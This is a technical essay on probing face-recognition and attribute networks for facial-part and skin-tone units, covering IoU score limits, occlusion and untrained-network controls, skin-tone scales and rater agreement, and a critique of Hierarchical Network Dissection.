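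Shifting the crop moves the eyes and mouth along with the nose, so it can't distinguish a unit that responds to the nose from one that responds to the gap between the eyes and mouth. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to cover only the nose. If the unit is just as active over the covered nose, it wasn't responding to the nose. If its activity falls, the experimenter should also cover a patch of cheek of the same size, because any large patch may disturb the network. The activation threshold should stay at the value set on uncovered faces. Otherwise the procedure will lower it until the unit counts as active somewhere again.

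Two existing datasets provide pictures for this test. *Face Mask Removal with Region-attentive Face Inpainting* presents a dataset of CelebA photographs with five types of face mask drawn over them, though a mask hides the nose and mouth together. *Mask-FPAN* (2022) describes a version of CelebAMask-HQ with objects added in front of the face and labelled separately.

The original CelebAMask-HQ labels could mislead because annotators guessed the outline of the hidden portion when a facial part was partly covered, and skipped only parts that were completely hidden. If a hand partly covers a nose, the nose label can therefore include pixels that show fingers. Those pixels raise the score of a unit that responds to position and lower the score of one that responds to visible noses. The experimenter should remove them from the label before scoring.

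A third check is to run the same procedure on an untrained network. Bau and colleagues included a randomly weighted AlexNet among the networks they dissected. For faces, the untrained network would have the same design as the one under test and be given the same aligned photographs. The tip of a nose is often bright with shadows beside it, so some random filters will respond to it. If the untrained network has ten nose units and the trained one has twelve, training has added little. A large difference is better evidence that the network learned to detect noses, but the units might still be responding to position, which a network trained only on aligned faces could also learn to use.

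Another check takes even less computation because it needs no network. The experimenter draws one fixed patch in the middle of the picture and computes its IoU with the nose labels. If a unit scores no higher than a patch of the same area, its score is not evidence that it responds to noses.

### Why a perfect nose unit can score only 0.125

Aligned faces also limit how high a unit can score. Network Dissection counts each unit as active on only 0.5% of positions, while a nose appears in every photograph and might cover 4% of each one. Even if every active position fell on a nose, the unit would cover only an eighth of the total nose area.

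To get the general rule, let $q$ be the share of all pixels on which the unit is active and $p$ the share that the concept covers. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller region, and the union can't be smaller than the larger region. So

$$\text{IoU} \leq \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

With $q = 0.005$ and $p = 0.04$, the limit is 0.005 / 0.04 = 0.125. The table gives the limit for parts of other sizes, assuming they appear in every photograph. The 1% threshold comes from the 2020 study that removed units from a scene classifier.

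| Share of each picture that the part covers | Limit at 0.5% active | Limit at 1% active | Limit at 10% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 4% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

At the usual setting, the limit is inversely proportional to the size of the part, so the fixed cut-off of 0.04 is much stricter for larger parts. To pass it, about 12% of a unit's active pixels must fall on a part that covers 1% of the picture, 35% on a part that covers 4%, and 81% on a part that covers 10%. The limit also depends on how annotators divide the face. Broden merges "left" and "right" labels, whereas CelebAMask-HQ keeps the two eyes separate, so the limit for a unit that responds to one eye is about twice as high with the CelebAMask-HQ labels.

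Teotia and colleagues found many units for the cheek region in their face networks and very few for the nose, and they attribute this to the larger area of the cheeks. One might expect small parts to collect most of the units, because the best possible score is lower for a large region, but a large region is also easier for a coarse activation map to hit. Their cheek region also had about twice as many labels to match as their nose region, and several of the cheek labels, such as rosy cheeks and stubble, apply to only some faces.

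The value $p$ is the share of all the pixels in the dataset, not of a single picture. If eyeglasses cover 8% of a face but only 5% of the people wear them, they cover 0.4% of all pixels, and the limit is 0.8. The object units that Bau and colleagues display can score as high as 0.29 for the same reason. A dog or a train may fill much of the picture it is in, but most Broden pictures contain neither.

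Adding pictures without faces also raises the limit. If only a fifth of the probing dataset shows faces, noses cover 0.8% of all pixels and the limit rises from 0.125 to 0.625, because a nose unit can be inactive on the other pictures and use its whole allowance of active pixels on faces. Dethy's dataset included textures, so its limits may have been higher than those for a set of faces alone.

The limit can also rise because the software sets the threshold on the small map before enlarging it and filling in the pixels between positions. Around a very sharp peak, the active region can then cover almost four cells instead of one. The inequality still holds if $q$ is the share of active pixels after enlargement, so the experimenter should measure that share instead of assuming 0.5%.

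Loosening the threshold raises the maximum possible score, which peaks when the active region is the same size as the part. An eye and a cheek differ in size, so no single threshold suits both. Lin and colleagues kept the top 10% of each map, which allows a score of up to 0.4 for a nose that covers 4% of the picture. But they applied this threshold to each picture separately, so a unit whose activity varies at all across a picture has an active region even when the nose is hidden. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those from a threshold set over the whole dataset.

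Another option is to divide each score by its limit. A nose score of 0.06 would then count as about half of what was possible, making comparisons with smaller parts fairer. But this would not correct for the effect of position. In a 7 × 7 map, 0.5% of positions is about one position in every four photographs. A unit active only in the central cell would score 0.125, the same as a perfect nose unit, if that cell always lay inside the nose.

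## Labelling skin tone: scales, raters and the Skin Tone in the Wild dataset

An outline of the skin shows where it is but not how dark it is, so a dataset for probing skin tone needs a label for each face as a whole. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) distinguish a person's true skin colour from the apparent colour in a photograph, which also depends on the light and the camera. They measure apparent colour because a computer vision model receives only the photograph. This is sensible for checking whether a model does worse on some pictures than on others, but it is a problem when searching for skin-tone units. If the label gets darker whenever the picture does, any unit that responds to dim pictures will match it. The label should therefore reflect the person's true skin colour, even though the experimenter usually has only photographs to judge it from.

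### Scales for human raters

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the most widely used scale in 1975 to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It began with four types, and types V and VI, for darker skin, came later. Type I skin always burns and never tans, while type VI skin never burns. A Fitzpatrick type therefore records how someone's skin burns and tans, which a photograph doesn't show. Strictly speaking, a trained practitioner has to assign it in person, as Pangelinan (2024) points out in *The CHROMA FIT Dataset*.

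Google released a ten-tone alternative in 2022 with its designer, the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk. The Monk scale describes how skin looks, and Monk chose its colours to cover the range of skin tones across the Americas. Schumann, Olanubi, Monk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* that ten tones allow finer distinctions than six without overloading annotators, as an older 36-shade chart might.

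*Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) tests how well these scales track real skin. More than 1,700 people rated their own skin, which was also measured with a colorimeter, a handheld sensor with its own light. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, participants' skin ranged from about 30 to 70. One step on the Fitzpatrick scale corresponded to 14.7 points of lightness, and one step on the Monk scale to 7.4. The best statistical models, which included race as well as measured colour, explained 30% of the variation in Fitzpatrick ratings and 57% in Monk ratings. The Monk scale is therefore the better one for labelling faces, though even people rating their own skin used it imprecisely.

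### Measuring colour from pixels

Software can avoid raters altogether by computing a score from the pixels. It first converts their red, green and blue values to CIELAB, a colour system that approximates human vision. In CIELAB, $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The value $a^*$ runs from green to red, and $b^*$ from blue to yellow. Two angles summarise these numbers for skin. The individual typology angle, or ITA, combines lightness with yellowness, and the hue angle $h^*$ places the skin between red and yellow:

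$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi} \qquad\qquad h^* = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* lists the six standard ITA classes: very light (55° or more), light (41° to 55°), intermediate (28° to 41°), tan (10° to 28°), brown (−30° to 10°) and dark (below −30°). Thong and colleagues separate light from dark skin at a lightness of 60, and red from yellow skin at a hue of 55°.

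A face whose skin averages $L^* = 55$, $a^* = 12$ and $b^* = 18$ has an ITA of arctan(5/18), or about 16°, which makes it "tan". Its hue angle is arctan(18/12), or about 56°, which is about one degree above the cutoff for yellow. Its lightness is below 60, so it also counts as "dark", although two of the six ITA classes are darker than tan.

The photograph can't establish this person's Fitzpatrick type, which depends on how their skin reacts to the sun. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, number the ITA classes I to VI, which would make this face type IV. For the Monk scale, software can pick the reference swatch with the nearest colour, which here is tone 6. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, labelled 3,200 computer-generated portraits this way.

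Schumann and colleagues advise against matching pixels to swatches. They tried it on photographs that Monk had labelled, and the results were inaccurate even after they cropped a patch of bare skin by hand. One reason may be that the four lightest swatches have an $L^*$ of about 88 to 94, while the lightest skin Cook and colleagues measured was about 70. A correctly exposed pale face is therefore closest to tone 5, and it would have to be overexposed to match tones 1 to 4. Annotators don't have this problem because they treat the swatches as a guide to how light a person looks.

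Even in controlled light, the result depends on which pixels the software uses. *True to Tone?* (2026) compared four ways of extracting skin colour from studio portraits and found that the methods could put the same person in different ITA classes, so the researchers chose each label by majority vote.

### Red and yellow skin of the same lightness

Suppose two faces both have $L^* = 60$ and $b^* = 16$, but $a^*$ is 18 for the first and 8 for the second. Both have an ITA of 32°, because the ITA formula leaves out $a^*$. Their hue angles are 42° and 63°, so the first is clearly red and the second clearly yellow.

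Thong and colleagues found that such differences are common. In the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits with self-reported ethnicity, lightness was enough to separate Black from White people, but not once other groups were included. White, Latino and Asian people had similar lightness, but Asian people's skin was mostly on the yellow side, while White and Latino people varied more in hue. Black and Indian people were darker than the rest, and Black people's skin was yellower than Indian people's.

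The same measurements show that CelebAMask-HQ, a dataset of celebrity photographs with facial parts outlined by hand, covers skin colour unevenly. Of its faces, 47% were light and red, 27% light and yellow, 19% dark and red, and 6% dark and yellow. An experimenter who used these photographs to look for a "dark skin" unit in a network would mostly be testing for dark, reddish skin.

Labels can also unintentionally mix lightness and hue. When Thong and colleagues edited faces to look more like those labelled "pale" in CelebA, both lightness and hue changed. Edits along their own lightness direction did not change hue. A unit that matches the "pale skin" label could therefore be responding to how red the skin is.

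### What exposure and make-up do to the label

CIELAB makes it easy to work out what a change of exposure does to the face in the example. Except for very dark colours, its three values depend on cube roots of the amount of light. If the camera records $k$ times as much light, then

$$L^*_{\text{new}} = \sqrt[3]{k}\,(L^* + 16) - 16, \qquad a^*_{\text{new}} = \sqrt[3]{k}\,a^*, \qquad b^*_{\text{new}} = \sqrt[3]{k}\,b^*$$

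The table applies this to the example face. The last row instead supposes that make-up reddens the skin and darkens it slightly.

| Picture of the same person | $L^*$, $a^*$, $b^*$ | Two-way label | ITA class | Nearest Monk swatch | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55, 12, 18 | Dark | Tan (16°) | 6 | 56° |
| Twice the light | 73, 15, 23 | Light | Light (46°) | 5 | 56° |
| A third of the light | 33, 8, 12 | Dark | Dark (−53°) | 8 | 56° |
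| Blush | 51, 20, 18 | Dark | Brown (3°) | 7 | 42° |

Exposure alone moves this person from the second-lightest ITA class to the darkest. The hue angle doesn't change, because $a^*$ and $b^*$ change in proportion, though coloured light would change it. When Thong and colleagues relit a face with software, lightness changed less, by up to 6 points, and hue stayed stable.

A drop to a third of the light is plausible. Cook and colleagues compared photographs of eight people taken on the same day with three cameras, and one camera's pictures were on average 21.7 lightness points darker than another's, almost exactly the difference between the first and third rows of the table.

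The evidence about make-up is weaker. Balestri noticed that the women in the generated portraits often wore blush or other warm make-up, and that their skin measured darker than the men's on the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales, but didn't test whether the make-up caused the difference. If it did, this would matter for a search through celebrity photographs, because skin-tone labels that partly reflected make-up would also partly reflect gender.

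Colour correction can help when the picture contains something of known colour. Krishnapriya and colleagues used police mugshots taken against a standard grey background. They averaged the background's red, green and blue values, then scaled each colour across the whole picture so that the background came out the same grey. Photographs from the web rarely include such a reference.

### How far raters agree

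Krishnapriya and colleagues asked three people to assign Fitzpatrick types to 1,949 of these mugshots, all of African-American men. They had drawn the pictures in two groups for a study of false matches. All three raters agreed on 36% of the pictures in one group and 31% in the other. They gave three different answers for about 5% of all the pictures. Showing the raters an example face for each type didn't make them more consistent, and correcting the colours helped only a little. After both changes, every pair of raters was within one type of each other on at least 89% of the pictures.

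The team then computed ITA automatically. The software found the face, outlined the skin, excluding the eyes and lips, discarded pixels whose colour fell outside a typical skin range, and averaged the rest. The resulting skin type matched the raters' consensus for 56% of the first group and 55% of the second, and was within one type for about 97% of each.

The researchers conclude that the software's labels agree with people's about as well as people's labels agree with each other, which is a reasonable conclusion for mugshots. But they set their own ITA boundaries for these pictures after finding that the standard classes overlapped heavily with the raters' types. "Within one type" is also easy to meet on a six-type scale, since labelling every man V would meet it for all those of type IV, V or VI. The researchers leave open whether the method works on photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions.

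Schumann and colleagues tested the Monk scale under varied light. They photographed 19 people, including at least one at every tone, and took all the pictures of each person within four hours so that a tan couldn't develop or fade. Their dataset, MST-E, has 1,515 images. Trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines rated each image, with five annotators per country. Agreement within a country, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 to 0.96 for well-lit pictures and 0.82 to 0.95 for badly lit ones. Across all the countries, the median rating was within one tone of Monk's own label for all but one person.

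Having people rate skin tone works much better than matching pixels to swatches, apparently because raters allow for the picture's exposure, which a formula applied to skin pixels can't do. In Cook and colleagues' experiment with three cameras, one camera's pictures were 21.7 points darker than another's, but people's Monk ratings differed by only about 0.3 of a tone.

Raters also seem to take race into account. In the same experiment, people who identified as White got ratings about 2.1 tones lighter than people who identified as Black with the same measured skin lightness. Raters of every race showed this pattern, and the brightness of the photographs didn't explain it. The experiment used only eight faces, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the estimate is several times larger than the effect of the camera. Raters' labels may therefore partly reflect facial features that people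 associate with race. A unit that responds to face shape and ignores colour could match such labels quite well.

Agreement between raters doesn't rule this out, because they may share the bias. It can also hide differences between raters in different places. For one person in MST-E, professional photographers in India mostly chose tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7.

### Skin Tone in the Wild

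MST-E has too few people to represent each tone well. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger dataset, with 42,313 images of 3,564 people. They took the images from eight existing collections: Labeled Faces in the Wild, CelebA, FairFace, CASIA Face Africa, CASIA-FaceV5, FEI, Faces94 and Faces95.

All images of a person share one Monk label. The label therefore doesn't change with the lighting, which makes it suitable for finding a skin-tone unit. Annotators saw photographs of each person side by side with reference faces for the Monk tones, including dim and partly covered examples. Under a ten-page protocol, they were to judge the visible skin and not infer its tone from race or lighting. It is not known whether such an instruction can remove the bias that Cook and colleagues measured.

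One expert labelled all 3,564 people. Two more annotators then labelled 1,000 of them, 100 at each tone. Annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time, compared with 10% and 28% for guessing. The researchers also report an intraclass correlation of 0.94. It is high despite the low exact agreement because it measures disagreements relative to the differences between people, and in a sample spread evenly from tone 1 to tone 10, confusing 4 with 5 hardly affects it. The labels are good enough to tell light, medium and dark skin apart, but not reliable enough to distinguish adjacent tones.

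The sample of 1,000 also shows that, by the expert's labels, the dataset has at least 100 people at each tone. The images are spread less evenly across tones than the people are, and tones 1, 9 and 10 were the hardest to find. CASIA Face Africa supplied the most people at tones 7 to 10, and FairFace also supplied many of the darker faces, while CASIA-FaceV5 and FEI mainly supplied tones 3 and 4. Skin tone is therefore confounded with source collection. Each collection has its own cameras, backgrounds and cropping, so a unit that responds to these features of CASIA Face Africa would be mistaken for one that responds to dark skin. Experimenters can check for this by repeating the comparison within a single collection that covers many tones, such as FairFace.

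Matias and colleagues used the dataset to train SkinToneNet, a network that predicts the Monk tone from the whole photograph. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and kept all of each person's images in the same part. To test the effect of this separation, they also split the images at random, so that the same people could appear in both parts. With the random split, accuracy averaged over the tones was 90.5% on the test images but only 35.6% on a separate set of people the network had never seen. With each person's images kept together, it was 44.9% on the test images and 40.0% on the separate set.

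The random split had let the network recognise people and recall their labels. This risk is even greater when predicting skin tone from the embeddings of a face recognition network, because the network has been trained to produce similar embeddings for images of the same person. If the same people appear in the training and test sets, the predictor could score highly on any label that stays fixed for a person, even one assigned to each person by coin toss.

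The table gives SkinToneNet's accuracy with people kept apart, on the new dataset and on others that played no part in its training.

| Test images | Exact tone | Within one tone |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 28% |
| Skin Tone in the Wild | 43% | 87% |
| MST-E, all images | 40% | 86% |
| MST-E, one well-lit image per person | 64% | 100% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26% | 71% |
| FACET | 27% | 70% |

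On its own dataset, SkinToneNet's predictions match the labels about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other. Its predictions were within one tone of the label more often when it was given the whole picture than when it was given only the skin (90% against 76%, weighting the rarer tones more heavily). The researchers think the surroundings help the model estimate the lighting. The model could also be using the background to identify which collection a photograph came from, but the results on MST-E suggest that this isn't the main reason it performs well.

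It still fails under harsh shadows, strong colour casts and heavy over- or underexposure, and Matias and colleagues warn that a person of tone 10 can look like tone 3 in intense light. They ran it on popular face collections, including CelebA and VGGFace2, and found few faces at tones 6 to 10. Its predictions are useful for an overall count like this, where frequent errors of one tone matter less. Using them as labels in a search for skin-tone units would be riskier, because a unit could match them by reproducing the same lighting errors.

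### Telling a skin-tone unit from a brightness unit

Suppose an experimenter has one photograph of each person and labels each one "dark" or "bright". These are the two skin-tone categories in the Face Dictionary, the set of labelled faces used in Hierarchical Network Dissection. If skin lightness averages 45 in the "dark" photographs and 65 in the "bright" ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, a unit that responds only to brightness can sort 84% of the photographs correctly with a cut-off at 55. It would look like a skin-tone unit, but its response to the same person would change in a darker room.

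Ten tones in place of two don't solve this, since a brightness unit would also put the ten groups in roughly the right order. The experimenter needs several photographs of each person in different light. Let $r_{ij}$ be the unit's response to photograph $j$ of person $i$, $t_i$ the person's tone and $B_{ij}$ the brightness of the picture. A simple model is

$$r_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\, t_i + \gamma\, B_{ij} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

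where $u_i$ stands for everything else about the person and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for everything else about the photograph. Between two photographs of the same person, $t_i$ and $u_i$ stay the same, so a consistent change in response as the light changes gives an estimate of $\gamma$. After subtracting that effect, the experimenter can compare people of different tones to estimate $\beta$. A skin-tone unit should have a large $\beta$ and a small $\gamma$, and a brightness unit the reverse. Even a large $\beta$ could still come from face shape, which belongs to $u_i$ and may vary with tone.

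The experimenter should also keep every rater's answer, not just the consensus, to see whether a unit's apparent errors fall on the faces that people disagree about. More ratings make the average steadier. If one rating has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ has

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If agreement between raters is 0.82, the lowest in MST-E, averaging three ratings gives a reliability of 0.93, and averaging ten gives 0.98. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten raters, two from each of five regions, for pictures taken in poor or unknown light. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, so colorimeter readings for a subset of the people would also be valuable.

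Extra photographs of the same people can't make up for having too few people. If a unit's responses vary as much between people of one tone as between photographs of one person, 500 pictures of 100 people give an average about four times as precise as 500 pictures of five people. MST-E has only one person at tone 7 and one at tone 10, so a unit that responds to either tone could be responding to that person instead. MST-E is better suited to measuring the effect of light because it has about 80 pictures per person, but its licence forbids using them to train a model, including one that predicts tone from embeddings. Skin Tone in the Wild has 3,564 people, with an average of 12 pictures each, but FairFace doesn't identify the people in its photographs, so many of them may appear only once. Skin Tone in the Wild also has only one annotator's label for 2,564 of its people.

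## Hierarchical Network Dissection: a dictionary of 50 facial concepts

Network Dissection labels each unit with the concept whose image region it overlaps best, which causes two problems on faces. First, many facial concepts occupy the same region. A nose and a "pointy nose" have the same outline, so a unit that matches one will match the other almost as well, but the method keeps only the best match. Second, some concepts, such as apparent age, have no outline to match.

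Teotia and colleagues devised Hierarchical Network Dissection to avoid both problems, and published it in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in March 2022. They used it to search six networks for facial parts, skin tone and other concepts. Four of the networks predict age, gender, beauty or smiling. The team describes the other two as facial recognition models, though this is doubtful for one of them.

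### The Face Dictionary

The probing dataset, called the Face Dictionary, has 50 concepts. Twelve are global concepts, which are categories of apparent age, gender, ethnicity or skin tone. Skin tone has only two categories, "dark" and "bright". The other 38 concepts are local and include facial parts such as the nose, attributes such as eyeglasses or rosy cheeks, and action units, which are small muscle movements like raising an eyebrow.

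The photographs and their labels come from three existing datasets: EmotioNet for action units, CelebA for attributes, and UTKFace for age, gender and ethnicity. For each local concept, software estimated a region from facial landmarks, so concepts in the same part of the face have nearly the same region.

The dictionary also inherits flaws from its source datasets. Some of UTKFace's pictures came from web searches for phrases like "Asian boy", which, as *FairFace* points out, may return only stereotypical faces. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) judged some CelebA labels inconsistent and others, including "young", dependent on gender. Many labels are also correlated. Across all 202,599 CelebA images, Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found a correlation of 0.80 between "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick", and −0.79 between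 "wearing lipstick" and "male". A unit that seems to respond to lipstick could therefore be responding to some other difference between the women and men in CelebA.

Teotia and colleagues do not say where the "dark" and "bright" labels came from, which matters because raters and software treat lighting differently.

### Stage I: scoring concepts that have no location

For global concepts, the method ignores where a unit is active and looks only at how strongly it responds to each photograph. Let $a_i$ be the unit's activation on photograph $i$. Software ranks the photographs by activation, with rank $r_i = 1$ for the weakest and $r_i = N$ for the strongest of $N$. The score for a subgroup $g$ with $n_g$ photographs is the average of rank times activation, and dividing by the total over all the subgroups of the same property turns it into a share:

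$$CS_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} r_i\, a_i \qquad\qquad P_g = \frac{CS_g}{\sum_h CS_h}$$

For a property with two subgroups, such as skin tone, the unit counts as biased towards a subgroup if that subgroup's share exceeds 0.55, compared with about 0.50 for a unit with no preference. With four subgroups, the cut-off is 0.30, compared with about 0.25 for a unit with no preference.

Four photographs are enough to show the arithmetic:

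| Dark faces | Light faces | Dark score | Light score | Dark share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | (4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8) / 2 = 3.0 | (2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.6) / 2 = 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.7 | (4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6) / 2 = 2.1 | (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.7) / 2 = 1.9 | 0.525 |

The unit in the top row qualifies as a dark-skin unit, and the one in the bottom row doesn't. In the bottom row, dark and light faces both have an average activation of 0.75, and the dark face has the higher activation in two of the four possible pairings. The dark share is still above one half because the formula gives extra weight to the single strongest response.

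Teotia and colleagues themselves call their thresholds lenient, and it is possible to work out roughly how lenient. Suppose that the two subgroups have equally many photographs and that the activations are all of similar size, so that the ranks decide the score. If $w$ is the probability that a randomly chosen dark face activates the unit more than a randomly chosen light face, then for a large dataset

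$$P_{\text{dark}} \approx \frac{1}{4} + \frac{w}{2}$$

A share of 0.55 corresponds to $w = 0.6$, so the unit passes if dark faces score higher in 60% of the pairings, compared with 50% by chance. If the activations are instead spread evenly from zero upwards, about 57% is enough.

This is a serious weakness, especially for skin tone. If brightness varies within each group with a standard deviation of 10 points, a unit that responds only to the brightness of the picture would reach $w = 0.6$, and so pass as a skin-tone unit, if the two groups' average brightness differed by just 3.6 points. Cook and colleagues found much larger differences between cameras.

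### Stages II and III: a part of the face, then its details

Stage II uses IoU again to find the local concept whose region best overlaps the unit's activation. It then assigns the unit to the part of the face that concept belongs to, such as the cheek or eye region. Each unit is assigned to only one part, even if it responds to two.

Stage III then compares the concepts within that part. It uses the photographs that have at least one of these concepts, and scores each concept $k$ in the same way as a global subgroup. A photograph can count towards several concepts, since a man can have both stubble and rosy cheeks. This makes the scores hard to tell apart, so the method multiplies each one by the unit's IoU with the concept before converting to shares:

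$$P_k = \frac{CS_k \times \text{IoU}_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} CS_j \times \text{IoU}_j}$$

A unit matches every concept whose share exceeds $1.5/K$, where $K$ is the number of concepts in that part of the face. This threshold is one and a half times the average share for the region. With ten concepts, the cut-off is 0.15, so as many as six could match the same unit. The rule avoids discarding a runner-up just because another concept scored higher, but it also makes matches more common.

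The cut-off is also slightly stricter where there are fewer concepts, because each concept's own score counts toward the average it has to beat. With four concepts, the top one must score 1.8 times the average of the other three, while with eight, about 1.6 times is enough. The nose region has roughly half as many concepts as the cheek region, so nose concepts are at a small disadvantage.

Teotia and colleagues illustrate Stage III with unit 142 of their gender classifier. Network Dissection would label this unit "5 o'clock shadow", the concept with the highest IoU (0.191). "Rosy cheeks" has an IoU of only 0.111, but Stage III gives it a share of 0.228, compared with 0.188 for 5 o'clock shadow. Dividing each share by its IoU shows that rosy cheeks had about twice the score of 5 o'clock shadow before the scaling, so the unit must have responded more strongly to the faces labelled with rosy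 cheeks.

The researchers take this as evidence that IoU alone does not fully describe a unit, which seems right. It is less clear that "rosy cheeks" is a better label. They note elsewhere that rosy cheeks occur mostly on women's faces, while 5 o'clock shadow occurs on men's. In a network that classifies gender, a unit that responds more to women than to men would produce the same shares even if it did not respond to rosiness.

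Scores based on average activations are prone to this sort of mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, and two that are similar to the Stage I score both failed. These were the difference in mean activation between images with and without a concept, and AUC, which is the probability $w$ above. If a unit responds to all women and a label covers only some of them, the unit's average activation on those women is just as high as on the rest, so the narrow label gets a nearly perfect score. Multiplying by IoU, which did pass the tests, should help in Stage III. Stage I has no such correction, though the problem is smaller there because every face belongs to some subgroup.

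### Six networks

Teotia and colleagues looked mainly at layers near the output, where earlier research had found most of the high-level concepts.

| Network | Training photographs | Design | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | VGGFace2 | Inception-ResNet v1 | 99.6% on Labeled Faces in the Wild |
| FairFace network | FairFace | ResNet-50 | 86.8% on validation data |
| Age | IMDB-WIKI | ResNet-50 | Average error of 6.6 years |
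| Gender | IMDB-WIKI | ResNet-50 | 90.8% |
| Beauty | SCUT-FBP5500 | ResNet-18 | Mean squared error of 0.137 on a 1–5 scale |
| Smile | CelebA | ResNet-50 | 91.2% |

FaceNet had by far the most varied units. It was the only network with units for the great majority of the local concepts, and many of its units were biased towards particular subgroups of all four global properties, including skin tone. The FairFace network matched far fewer local concepts, most of which cover a large area of the face. Facial parts were its most common type of concept, whereas attributes were most common in every other network except the beauty model.

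The FaceNet result is the most relevant because that network was trained on identity. It is reasonable evidence that such training can produce units whose active regions fall on recognisable parts of the face. The evidence about skin tone is weaker because a unit that responds to brightness could easily be mistaken for a skin-tone unit.

The researchers suggest that FaceNet's global units may encode biases in the distribution of its training photographs. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that sex, ancestry and skin pigment are stable traits, so responding to them would help a network recognize faces even if its training set were perfectly balanced. Calling such units "biased" is a bit misleading, since the word here means only that a unit responds more to some groups than to others, not that the network makes more errors on any group.

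We also can't conclude much from the contrast between the two networks, because they differ in their design, the number and kind of training photographs, and the layer examined. The researchers attribute the FairFace network's narrow range to a poorer representation, which is plausible given its lower accuracy, but these other differences could also contribute.

### Many cheek units and few nose units

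The cheek region had the most matching units in every network except the beauty model, where the eye region had the most. Very few units matched the nose region. The original Network Dissection gave the same pattern on the same photographs. Differences in size complicate the comparison between parts because a part's size affects the highest IoU a unit can reach. Stage II complicates it further by making the parts compete for each unit.

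Suppose a nose covers 2 squares of a grid and the cheeks cover 8. A unit is active on 6 squares, covering the whole nose and the 4 nearest squares of cheek. Its IoU is 2/6, or 0.33, with the nose and 4/(6 + 8 − 4), or 0.40, with the cheeks. Stage II therefore assigns the unit to the cheeks, even though its active region is centred on the nose. The activation maps in these layers are coarse enough for this to happen often. So the low count of nose units isn't good evidence that the networks don't encode noses, and some of the "cheek units" may well respond to noses.

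### Does the FairFace network recognise people?

Teotia and colleagues trained the FairFace network on 80,000 triplets in each pass through the data. A triplet normally consists of two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. Training moves the embeddings of the first two closer together and the third farther away. Building such triplets requires knowing which photographs show the same person.

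FairFace doesn't label which photographs show the same person. Its creators detected faces in a huge public collection of Flickr photographs and had crowd workers label them for race, gender and age. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), an independent survey, also lists the dataset's task as classifying those three attributes. Teotia and colleagues do not say how they formed the same-person pairs.

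They may have paired two altered copies of each photograph. The network would then have learned to recognise the photograph, including its lighting and background, more than the person. Or they may have paired faces with the same race, gender and age group, which would effectively make the network an attribute classifier. The second possibility would fit their remark that, for each global property, the network's units strongly favoured individual subgroups, though many of FaceNet's units did too.

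Teotia and colleagues could also conceivably have used another dataset with a similar name. *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition whose training set has 100,186 images of 4,297 identified people, with labels for light and dark skin. Teotia and colleagues say their dataset has about 100,000 images, which would fit either one, but they cite the FairFace dataset that has no identity labels.

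The published account doesn't rule out any of these, and the validation accuracy of 86.8% doesn't help, because it isn't clear what counted as a correct answer. It seems safest to exclude this network when asking what training on identity produces. That leaves FaceNet as the only network in the study that clearly recognises people.

### Age, gender, beauty and smiling

The four attribute classifiers are useful mainly as a check on the method. Most units in the age network responded more strongly to particular age groups, and the gender network had a balanced mix of units for men and for women. Both results are expected, so the method at least finds the concepts that a network has to learn.

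The beauty network was the only one with many units for facial action units, and its most common global concept was skin tone. Teotia and colleagues suggest that facial expression and whether skin is tanned both influence judgments of beauty. They didn't test whether the network's scores depended on either.

The researchers were most surprised by the smile network, which they had trained on 6,000 CelebA photographs, none of them in the Face Dictionary. Most of its units were biased towards one gender, and many matched "no beard" and "rosy cheeks", which are more common on women's faces. The researchers then checked the training data and found that 60% of the smiling faces were women's. They concluded that the network had picked up this skew and used it to learn faster.

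It is a good example of how dissection can prompt someone to look at the data. But 60/40 is close to the normal mix in CelebA. Xu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, give the figures for its test set:

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 6,892 | 3,094 | 69% |
| Not smiling | 5,354 | 4,620 | 54% |
| All | 12,246 | 7,714 | 61% |

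A gender skew among smiling faces helps a smile classifier only if the gender mix is different among faces that aren't smiling, and Teotia and colleagues don't report that mix. If their training data resembled the test set, gender would help a little, since guessing that every woman is smiling and every man isn't would be right 58% of the time. The smile classifiers that Xu and colleagues trained on CelebA were about 93% accurate, and without extra data augmentation their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between women and men, so they can't have relied heavily on gender.

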